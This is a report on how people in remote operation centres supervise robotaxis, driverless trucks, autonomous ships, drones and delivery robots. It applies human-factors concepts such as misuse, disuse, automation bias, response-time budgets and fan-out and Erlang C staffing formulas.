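# Supervising autonomous vehicles from remote operation centres: use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

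## Remote operation centres and the four categories of automation use

A remote operation centre is a facility from which people monitor, advise or control vehicles that otherwise drive, sail or fly themselves. The best documented centres currently serve robotaxis, which are taxis with no driver on board. Aurora (2026) also supports its driverless trucks from rooms in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. Shipowners run shore control centres for vessels with a reduced crew or none, drone companies oversee flights from the ground, and pavement delivery firms employ people to help robots that get stuck at kerbs. All of these workers look after machines that do most of their work unaided, but the urgency varies a good deal, because a stuck robot can usually wait a few minutes without much harm, while a drone in the air often can't.

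Research on supervising automation is older than remote operation centres. Psychologists and engineers did much of it in cockpits and process plants. Much of the vocabulary comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which sorts what people do with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

### A shift in Ann Arbor

May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities and ride-hailing firms, keeps all its remote operators at its headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It described their working day in a March 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Most of the operators work from 9:45 am to 6 pm. Before starting, they each fill in a questionnaire about whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager judges whether they are fit to work. They keep their phones out of sight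 and out of reach, and their workstations block general web browsing.

An operator's main task is to judge plans proposed by a vehicle's software. When a plan may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, the operator approves it or suggests a different one. The software then checks the suggestion against road conditions and can reject, adjust or delay it. Operators take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. With lunch, that leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. The company records operators' screens and reviews the interaction log for sessions that operators could have handled better. It turns some of these sessions into training simulations.

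Motional, whose robotaxi operators work in Las Vegas, gave the senator an example of a request. A car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops, and sends the centre a picture of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest fleet of the seven, wrote to the senator that a typical exchange takes a few seconds, after which the operator returns to a pool and waits for the next request from any car.

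The companies wrote these accounts themselves, for a politician who had publicly raised safety concerns about them. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies declined to disclose how often their operators step in, so outsiders cannot tell how busy such a shift is.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a machine performs a task while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. The person may approve every move or just receive one report a day. Researchers grade this range in "levels of automation". Supervisory control takes three forms in a remote operation centre, and they place quite different demands on the person.

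Remote monitoring means watching vehicles to notice problems that they have not reported, such as a car that has stopped across a tram line without its software detecting anything wrong. Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistance staff answer specific requests from the cars and do not continuously watch any of them. About 70 staff are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, too few to watch the cars closely. Under this arrangement, the staff depend on each car to detect when it needs help.

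Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information or advice while its own system keeps driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published a best practice for it in 2023. Aurora, which led the work on the definitions, follows this practice. The operator may suggest an action, but the vehicle alone determines whether and how to carry it out safely. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck is designed to perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The safe state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue is usually called a minimal risk condition.

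Remote driving, also called teleoperation, means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to describe it as part of its live service. Its operators may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

The distinction between assistance and driving is less clear than the letters suggest. Waymo told the senator that it has never used remote driving on the road. But Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) noted that some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. Waymo says this has happened only in training. Tesla lists a similar low-speed "nudge" among its ordinary commands, separately from direct control.

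Job titles don't settle the matter either, so anyone judging a centre should ask what the person at the desk can make the vehicle do. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists "technical supervisor" as the German government's term, "remote operator" as California's, and "safety driver" as one of the British terms. Motional told the senator that it uses no "remote assistance operators", but described staff who approve and suggest paths for its cars.

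### What Parasuraman and Riley meant by the four words

Parasuraman was a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Riley worked at Honeywell's technology centre in Minneapolis. Their paper, in the journal *Human Factors*, reviewed theoretical, experimental and analytical studies of the people who had to work with automation. Most writing on automation in the 1990s dealt with sensors, controls and software.

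Parasuraman and Riley defined automation as a machine, usually a computer, carrying out a function that a human previously carried out. Sheridan's definition in *Automation* is broader and covers everything that computers and machines can do to perform tasks for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently. The narrower definition has an advantage here because it always raises the question of what happened to the person who used to do the job. It also applies to individual functions rather than whole vehicles. Steering, deciding when to ask for help, and assigning each request to an operator are separate functions, the last of which is done by the centre's software but could be done by a human dispatcher. An operator may therefore be right to trust the automation of one function but wrong to trust that of another.

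Parasuraman and Riley define use as an operator voluntarily activating or disengaging automation. The term implies no praise or blame. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence use, but Parasuraman and Riley thought it hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much.

Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. How closely people monitor depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how visibly it displays its state. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

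Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so gave up much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as the common cause of disuse. These alarms often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs.

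Abuse, as a technical term, means that designers automate functions, and managers implement the automation, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". It does not require malice, although the word suggests it. Typically, engineers automate what they can, and the operator's job consists of whatever remains.

Use, misuse and disuse describe what operators do, while abuse describes what designers and managers do, usually long before the operator starts work. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and this could happen in a remote operation centre. If a manager assigns so many vehicles to each desk that nobody has time to study a proposed path, operators will start approving paths unread, which is misuse. If a designer adds an alarm for every hard braking, and nearly all of the events turn out to be harmless, operators will stop looking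 at the alarms, which is disuse. In either case, an investigator who examines only the operator's behaviour will miss the decision that led to it.

### Placing misuse and disuse in a table

A two-by-two table can show misuse and disuse for a single decision, with rows for whether the automation was right and columns for what the operator did. In the example below, a vehicle proposes a path around an obstacle.

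| | Operator relies on the automation | Operator intervenes or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation is right** | Appropriate reliance: the operator approves a safe path | Disuse: the operator refuses a safe path |
| **Automation is wrong** | Misuse: the operator approves an unsafe path | Appropriate intervention: the operator refuses an unsafe path |

Abuse has no cell, because it isn't a decision about one path. It changes how often operators end up in each of the others.

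*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) measures the two error cells, misuse and disuse, as probabilities. Misuse is the probability that a person errs when the automated aid is wrong, and disuse is the probability that a person errs when the aid is right. This scheme is practical for a remote operation centre because it needs only a log of what the vehicle proposed, what the operator answered, and which of them was right. Its weakness is that an operator can agree with the vehicle without relying on it. An operator who studies a bad path carefully but misjudges it counts as a misuser, just like one who never looked.

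A bad outcome does not prove that the decision to rely on automation was bad. In a hypothetical case, a vehicle's proposals are right 98 times in 100, an operator working from camera pictures alone would be right 95 times in 100, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the bad proposals from the good ones. Approving everything then produces two errors per hundred requests, while substituting the operator's own judgement produces five. Approving is the best option available, yet two requests in every hundred will still fall in the misuse cell. Refusing may also be sensible even when the vehicle is probably right, if a wrong approval could kill someone and a wrong refusal causes only a two-minute delay, but refusing a correct proposal still counts as disuse in the table.

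Dzindolet and colleagues define the terms by rational choice: misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would have maximised gains or minimised losses, and disuse is ignoring it when relying on it would have done so. This definition is better than the table's but harder to apply, because a reviewer has to work out what the operator could have known at the time. The table is safest to use on many decisions together, since a single decision in the misuse cell is very weak evidence about the operator who made it.

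### Automation bias

Why would a competent person approve an unsafe path? One answer is automation bias, a term that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined in 1996 for using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Put more simply, the machine's output takes the place of one's own checking. (Complacency, a close relative, means monitoring automation less closely than its failure rate calls for.)

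The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew made errors of this kind, and so would a remote operator who overlooked a car driving towards a flooded street because the car had sent no request. In a commission error, the person follows the automation when it is wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an American Airlines crew descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon and accepted the first match the flight computer listed. That beacon was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon hit a mountain.

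The order in which people receive information seems to affect whether they misuse or disuse automation. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A "contrast detector" displayed its result before they answered. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so misuse exceeded disuse, and this held whether the detector was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. In related studies, the students answered before seeing the detector's result, then chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or on the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers.

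The comparison is imperfect because the second group made a single choice about a reward, while the first made 200 separate judgements. Students looking at slides are also very different from trained staff. However, Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and May Mobility's operators approve plans proposed by the vehicle. Both companies therefore put the machine's answer before the person's, the order in which the students tended towards misuse.

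### Bainbridge's ironies

Fourteen years before Parasuraman and Riley, *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explained how well-meant automation produces bad jobs. Bainbridge drew on process plants and flight decks, and used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. Designers who think operators unreliable try to remove them, yet leave them every task the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor a system that management installed because it does the job better than the operator. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that people can keep up effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. When the system fails, the operator has to take over with skills that have faded through lack of practice and without an up-to-date picture of what is going on.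 The most successful systems, which hardly ever need intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. Some of the remedies may also have ironies of their own, as *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues of the field's standard ones, including training and procedures.

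### Where the scheme shows its age

Parasuraman and Riley wrote before machine learning drove vehicles and before staff in one room supervised thousands of them. The automation they knew, such as autopilots and warning systems, mostly followed rules written by engineers and stayed the same long enough for crews to learn how it behaved. A driving system trained on data changes with its software releases. About 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 per cent did by March 2026. An operator who learned in 2022 when to trust the car would now be relying on outdated knowledge.

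The idea of use is hard to apply to fleets, because managers and programmers now make many of the decisions that the 1997 paper treats as an operator's voluntary choice. An airline pilot can switch off an autopilot, but most of the remote operators in the senator's inquiry cannot switch off anything. Tesla's operators cannot even connect to a car at will, because software assigns the connections. An operator responsible for many vehicles also has to rely on the automation in all the others while helping one. It would be odd to call this misuse when the staffing plan requires it.

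Automation now also relies on people. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. The two-by-two table has no cell for this error, in which the automation relied on a person who was wrong.

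## Deciding what the remote operator is for

A remote operator was able to give a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus only because engineers had designed the car to send certain questions to a person. Every remote operation centre depends on similar choices about which functions the vehicle keeps, which ones the operator gets, and who has to notice when something goes wrong. The last of these is easy to overlook because no button or screen corresponds to it, but it probably affects the operator's working day the most.

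### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-step scale that Sheridan helped devise in 1978. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At step 9 it informs the person only if it decides to, and at step 10 it ignores the person.

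Parasuraman and colleagues first judge a proposed allocation by its effect on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A designer who follows that order is less likely to abuse automation in the 1997 sense, because they consider the operator before the engineering is finished.

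In an example that Waymo cited to Senator Markey, a remote operator responds to a robotaxi's request by suggesting a route, but the car delays taking it because its software has detected a cyclist about to enter the path. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the operator proposes merging back into the road, and the car does so.

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) works through the example of a ship's passage in sheltered water. The ship's controller navigates by itself in normal traffic. If the traffic becomes too dense, it sends the centre a request to intervene and keeps control while it waits. If nobody takes over in time, it falls back to a minimal risk condition, for instance by stopping and holding position. The ship column below adds what an operator might do after taking over.

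| Stage | Robotaxi needing a route | Ship in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Acquiring information** | The car's sensors collect it, and the operator sees what the car sends | Radar and cameras track other vessels, and the operator can add a radio call |
| **Analysing it** | The software finds the scene ambiguous, and the operator interprets it | The software predicts courses, and the operator judges what other crews intend |
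| **Deciding** | The operator suggests a route, and the software accepts, delays or rejects it | The operator chooses a course and speed |
| **Acting** | The car steers and brakes | The autopilot carries out the operator's choice |

In the robotaxi's decision stage, the remote operator suggests an action and the software can veto it. The 1978 scale assumes that the computer suggests and the person vetoes, so this arrangement is hard to place on it. Motional's and May Mobility's cars come closer to step 5 because they propose a plan for the operator to approve, though the software makes a further check afterwards. For the rest of the trip, a Waymo car is at about step 9, because the operator hears from it only when its software sends a request.

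The ship's operator makes the decision mainly because people on other ships are hard to predict. Rødseth and colleagues point out that engineers can model rocks, weather and visibility, but generally can't know what the person at another ship's helm will do in a complex situation. Even a prediction that is right most of the time may be too risky to steer by.

The scheme is useful for describing an allocation but less useful for predicting how well it will work. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague David Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. The table also omits responsibility. *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation* (2019) suggests defining autonomy by who is responsible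 instead of by what the machine does. This definition is more useful to someone running a centre, because a manager needs to know whether the operator is expected to be watching a camera feed, not only whether the operator can open it.

### Who has to notice trouble

In request-driven assistance, the vehicle's software must detect problems, and the operator only responds to its requests. Waymo described this to the senator in the most detail. Its cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could confidently proceed without help, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. The requests range from checking whether a car is occupied or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and each goes to an operator certified for that type of request. Waymo's public statement rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight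 from beginning to end. Aurora compares its operators to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests from both cars and riders. Once connected to a car, they may do more than Waymo's or Aurora's operators, including changing the car's path themselves. So a centre can give its operators a lot of power without requiring them to watch the cars.

Continuous monitoring makes the operator responsible for noticing trouble as well, and it has been the usual plan for ships. Veitch, Kaland and Alsos (2021), in *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy*, designed a shore control centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology for a single operator, who plans a voyage, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and assesses it afterwards. While preparing the design, they visited air traffic controllers who run remote airport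 towers from Bodø. The controllers turned on the ambient sound from the airfield to hear the aircraft engines. An operator needs cues like this to notice an unreported fault, but can answer a question about a blocked lane with much less information.

Rødseth and colleagues give cost as one reason why ships would get a watcher when robotaxis don't. A large ship is worth far more than a car and can do far more damage, so it makes sense to pay someone to supervise it. Most merchant ships also move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives a person ashore a realistic chance of understanding a problem in time.

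Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, falls somewhere in between. It told the senator that its operators, called TeleGuidance tacticians, monitor its robotaxis, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Zoox did not explain what tacticians should do if they spot trouble before the car does. A centre could have its operators watch the cars or only answer requests, but its managers should write down which. Otherwise the engineers may rely on operators to watch the cars while the operators believe their job is only to answer requests.

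### The errors each arrangement invites

The most worrying failure of request-driven assistance occurs when the software misreads a scene without recognising its mistake, so it sends no request and the operator has nothing to respond to. None of Parasuraman and Riley's terms for operators fits this case, because the operator had no decision to make and so did not rely on the car too much or too little. A request can also reach the centre but wait too long because everyone is busy or away from the desk.

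The other hazard is that the operator gives a wrong answer. The operator starts with no knowledge of the scene, may have only seconds to study it, and interprets it in terms of the question the car has sent. An operator asked for a route around a stationary bus may find a good one but overlook the bus's stop sign. Waymo's figure for requests that resolve themselves is reassuring about safety, but such requests might make wrong answers more likely, since operators have less reason to take care when most of their answers arrive too late to matter. This is a guess, but a centre could check it by comparing the accuracy of its operators' answers with how often the cars use them.

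An operator who monitors continuously might notice a problem when the software fails to request help. But people are poor at watching for rare events, so their attention lapses. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) advise against having one operator continuously watch one ship on which nothing happens most of the time. They prefer to have the automation alert the operator, who can do other things until then.

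Having a remote operator watch can also make a weak detector look acceptable on paper. An engineer who knows that the software misses some small boats may assume the operator will see them. When the operator eventually misses one too, investigators are likely to record complacency in the incident report. That may be accurate but incomplete. If the job required more sustained attention than people can give, the fault lies mainly in how tasks were allocated between operator and software, which is better described as abuse of automation.

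### Constrained autonomy

Rødseth and colleagues have spent several years looking for an arrangement in which the operator doesn't have to watch the ship but can still rescue it. They began with an eight-level scale that Rødseth proposed in 2017 and that Veitch and colleagues reproduce. The first four levels keep a crew on board: direct control, decision support, an automatic bridge that the crew supervises, and a bridge that is periodically unmanned. The other four, which have no crew on board, are remote control, automatic operation, constrained autonomy and full autonomy. Even at level 7, constrained autonomy, people ashore supervise continuously.

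A single scale mixes up several things. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, also by Rødseth, separates operational complexity, degree of automation and the operator's presence, which can be on the ship or in a remote centre. By 2021, Rødseth and colleagues were classifying ships by two times instead. The response deadline, $T_{DL}$, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep a function safe in a given situation. The maximum response time, $T_{MR}$, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. It is safe to leave the automation unwatched only if

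$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}$$

The comparison produces four modes, which this table gives under the names in the 2023 paper.

| Mode | Response deadline | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator exclusive** | Zero | Stay at the controls, ready to act immediately |
| **Operator assisted** | Above zero, but the software cannot calculate it | Keep paying attention, leaving only briefly and at the operator's own judgement |
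| **Constrained autonomous** | Known, and longer than the operator's response time | Respond to a warning, and otherwise do other work |
| **Full autonomy** | Unlimited | Nothing |

The automation may steer equally well in the second and third modes, but in the third it can also calculate how long it will cope. Rødseth and Wennersberg illustrate this with an ordinary autopilot. When there is no obstacle ahead for long enough, the operator can trust it and walk away. In waters with obstacles, the operator must supervise it constantly. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that sounds an alert early enough, the operator can walk away again, even though the autopilot has not changed.

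A 2023 paper concludes that autonomy has no levels: for a given function under given conditions, it is either present or absent. A year earlier, *Levels of autonomy for ships* (Rødseth, 2022) had offered a set of levels based on where the crew would work. The 2023 view is more practical for a centre because the centre can tell operators exactly when watching is part of their job.

The automation has to hand over before it reaches its limits, so the conditions under which it can run unwatched are narrower than those it can technically handle. A ship also has many functions, each with its own deadline, and the shortest deadline determines how long the operator has to respond. If navigation is safe for fifteen minutes but a failing generator needs attention in four, the operator has four minutes.

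Constrained autonomy depends on software reliably predicting how long it will remain safe, but Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that software can't reliably predict what other crews will do. The safety guarantee is therefore likely to be weaker in crowded water, where it is most needed, than on the open sea.

Rødseth and Wennersberg also doubt that owners will want fully autonomous ships. There will still have to be a captain somewhere, and once a centre has operators, leaving some of the complex situations to them costs less than automating everything. This makes economic sense, but it comes very close to abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. The time condition could keep it from becoming abuse, provided that someone works out the times honestly.

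### Working out a time budget

$T_{MR}$ ends when the operator is ready to act. A full budget also needs time to decide and time for the manoeuvre to take effect:

margin = warning time − (alert + orientation + decision + execution)

Alert time lasts until the operator turns to the right vessel, and orientation time lasts until they understand what is happening. Execution includes the delay in sending the command, which is usually tiny compared with the time a ship takes to turn or slow down.

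Rødseth (2022), in *Who will be first*, gives a typical speed of 30 km/h and an obstacle detection range of 6,000 metres for a ship, and 100 km/h and 50 metres for a car. The same slide lists crew reaction times of 12 minutes for the ship and 2 seconds for the car. These times are roughly the range divided by the speed, so they are better read as the time available than as the time a person needs.

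Suppose that the ship detects an anchored vessel at 6,000 metres, and that its software searches for a safe way past for two minutes before it requests help, leaving ten minutes of warning. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator in a centre can take over in under a minute, so the budget allows one minute for alert and orientation together. The decision and execution times are invented for illustration.

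| Seconds | Anchored vessel | Oncoming vessel | Operator busy for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 600 | 240 | 600 |
| Alert | 10 | 10 | 310 |
| Orientation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Decision | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Execution | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| **Margin** | **+240** | **−120** | **−60** |

The first case fits with four minutes to spare. In the second, the other vessel is approaching head-on at the same speed, so the two ships close the distance in six minutes instead of twelve. The operator is just as quick as before, but the budget fails by two minutes. Even if the software had asked for help at the moment of detection, the margin would have been exactly zero. In the third case the obstacle is at anchor again, but the operator is dealing with another ship when the warning arrives. (The one-minute estimate assumes a centre in which each operator looks after up to six ships, with colleagues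 behind them for complex incidents, so this is hardly far-fetched.)

If an operator would have too little time to respond, the centre can slow the ship, warn earlier or help the operator understand the situation faster. The display affects how quickly the operator can do this, and Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, require the interface to give the person enough time to understand the situation and act correctly. If the only help is a crew asleep on board, though, Rødseth and Wennersberg put the response time at around 20 minutes. A ship at 30 km/h covers 10 km in that time, which exceeds the 6 km detection range. They think such an arrangement may be feasible on the open sea, in fair weather and with a good long-range radar.

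A remote operator does not have enough time to take over a moving car safely in an emergency. Rødseth and Wennersberg cite driving experiments in which about seven seconds seemed enough for a safe takeover. At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 metres in that time, before any braking. Even if its sensors could see 300 metres ahead, less than four seconds would remain for everything else. Waymo told the senator that its requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. The car has to avoid those itself, and the operator has enough time to help only when the car has stopped or can safely carry on without an answer.

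Any real budget should be based on slow responses, because $T_{MR}$ is a maximum. The senator asked for average and worst-case times. Waymo gave a median for the connection and an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. An average is of little use here because a few long delays barely change it. If one request in 500 waited an extra five minutes, the average would rise by 0.6 seconds. Waymo can reply that its cars don't depend on a prompt answer. If that is true, it is a better defence than any response time.

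### Would the vehicle stay safe if nobody answered?

This question is a good test for any allocation, and Aurora has made passing it a safety requirement for its trucks. Waymo applies the same idea to crashes. Its cars alert an operator to confirm a collision, but are designed to pull over with or without the confirmation. If an allocation passes, the operator is there mainly to keep the service moving, and a late answer delays passengers by a few minutes. If it fails, the operator is part of the safety system, and the centre has to show that help will arrive in time even when the operator is slow and a second vehicle is calling.

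The effect of an unanswered request depends partly on how long the vehicle waits. A car that avoids one danger by stopping in a live traffic lane may create another. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, and Tesla provides for driving a car out of what it calls "a compromising position", because stopping isn't always enough. Motional leaves a car in its minimal risk condition if remote help cannot resolve the problem, and may also send someone to it in person. A ship that has stopped its engine can still drift, so Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer the term "fallback" state, meaning one whose risk has to be tolerable but generally won't be the minimum. A manager can run the test in a simulator or on a closed site by withholding answers to each type of request, first for a minute and then for an hour.

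Passing this test does not protect against a vehicle that never asks for help, and it offers little protection against a wrong answer. Waymo's cars sometimes ask when they could have managed alone, so a bad answer may leave the car worse off than no answer. The software can veto an answer, which helps when it can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. The veto helps much less when the car has asked what a scene means, because the software would have to catch a mistake about something it could not work out.

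## Deciding how many vehicles one operator can handle

Even when a car can safely wait for a remote operator's answer, the wait delays its passengers and often the traffic behind it. The length of the wait depends on how many other vehicles the operator is supervising. Companies have a strong reason to assign each operator many vehicles. Goodall (2024) points out in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* that a centre with one operator per vehicle saves money only if its staff earn less than drivers would.

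### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the operator ignores it. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. One robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

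$$\text{attention demand} = \frac{IT}{IT + NT}$$

If one robot takes a sixteenth of the operator's time, the operator can handle sixteen robots, so fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

The 1 stands for the vehicle the operator is helping while the others drive without help. If each vehicle runs for 600 seconds between requests and the operator needs 40 seconds to handle each request, fan-out is 600/40 + 1 = 16.

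Sixteen vehicles is the maximum for one operator, and it would make a poor target. Sixteen interactions of 40 seconds would keep the operator busy for the whole 640-second cycle, and each request would have to arrive exactly as the last one ended. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, the same operator could handle 11 vehicles.

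Neglect time is also harder to determine than the formula suggests. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens it, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robotaxi company could improve its ratio in the same way, but its passengers would have slower journeys. Neglect time also depends on the operator's trust. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated robots. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. The results were consistently too high, because real users stepped in earlier. Some had seen a dead end coming, but others did not trust the robot to get round small obstacles by itself. If the robot would have managed, stepping in out of distrust was disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it reduces the number of vehicles a person can handle. Centres that only answer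 requests largely avoid the problem, since their operators can rarely step in uninvited.

Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, solving the problem and giving the command. They expect the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows, so the formula probably overestimates how many robots one operator can handle in a large fleet.

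### Adding the time that vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time, $WT$, to the formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each vehicle in the example waits 20 seconds before the operator turns to it, fan-out drops from 16 to 600/60 + 1 = 11.

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The correction suits the second case better. If the operator sits idle for 20 seconds before noticing, the problem really has used up 60 seconds of working time. When a vehicle waits in a queue, however, the operator is helping another vehicle, so the formula counts the same seconds twice, as waiting for one vehicle and as interaction for the other. This double counting is forgivable because Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a conservative upper limit, not a prediction. But a manager who measures queueing time in a busy centre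 and puts it into the formula won't get a reliable staffing plan, because queueing time depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the manager is trying to find.

### Experiments with drones, cars and delivery robots

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves to their targets, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13, and used one of four decision aids. These ranged from a simple table of times to a highly automated system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

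Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. On average, drones waited 264 seconds for this reason and 35 seconds in queues. Adding these waits to the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the aid, with the smallest cut for the most automated one. An aid that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes seems to have made matters worse. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

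The percentages are uncertain because only three people used each aid. Everyone also had four drones throughout, so Cummings and Mitchell calculated the capacities rather than observing them. The finding about unnoticed problems is more useful, but it applies mainly to centres where operators have to find trouble themselves, as in the usual plan for ships. When vehicles send requests, operators have less to notice, and the queue of requests becomes the bigger concern.

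Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, studied simultaneous requests for help. They asked 23 people aged 18 to 28, none with experience of remote control, to guide simulated cars through motorway road works. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. In different trials, participants chose between paths that the car suggested, placed points for it to follow, or drew the path with the mouse.

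Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Workload varied almost as much by method, averaging 6.1 for choosing a path, 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing. People also missed more requests as the number rose, especially when they had to draw. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They also report that satisfaction was highest with two requests. This is doubtful, because they describe lower scores on their satisfaction scale as better but report a higher score for two requests than for one.

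The "one to three" figure counts simultaneous requests, which could come from a fleet of three vehicles or three hundred, depending on how often each car needs help. The experiment also used young, fresh participants, and at least one of the suggested paths was always good. Choosing a suggested path was the easiest method, but the experiment could not show how often a hurried operator would approve a bad one.

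There is less evidence from daily operations. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, citing The Korea Times, that operators of Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul went in two years from supervising two or three robots each to supervising more than 20. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original figure. This roughly fits the fan-out formula. For an operator with three robots, the formula gives a neglect time of twice the interaction time. If interventions become an eighth as frequent but take just as long, fan-out rises to 17. The rest of the gain may have come from shorter interventions, or the first operators may have had time to spare.

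### A shared pool is a queue

Fan-out suits an operator with a fixed group of vehicles. In a centre like Waymo's, any free operator can answer a request from any car, and the manager has to ask a different question: how many operators must be on duty for requests to get an answer soon enough? Telephone call centres have the same problem, and Goodall applies their standard formula, Erlang C, to remote operators. It gives the probability $P$ that a request has to wait:

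$$P = \frac{\frac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-A}}{\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!} + \frac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-A}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of operators on duty, and $A$ is the number who would be busy on average. The average wait is $P$ times the length of an interaction, divided by $N - A$. As $A$ approaches $N$, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the wait rises sharply.

In this illustrative example, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles sends one request per vehicle per hour, each request takes 40 seconds on average, and 70 operators are on duty. The requests add up to 120,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps an average of 33 operators busy. The table also shows the effect of doubling and quadrupling the number of requests.

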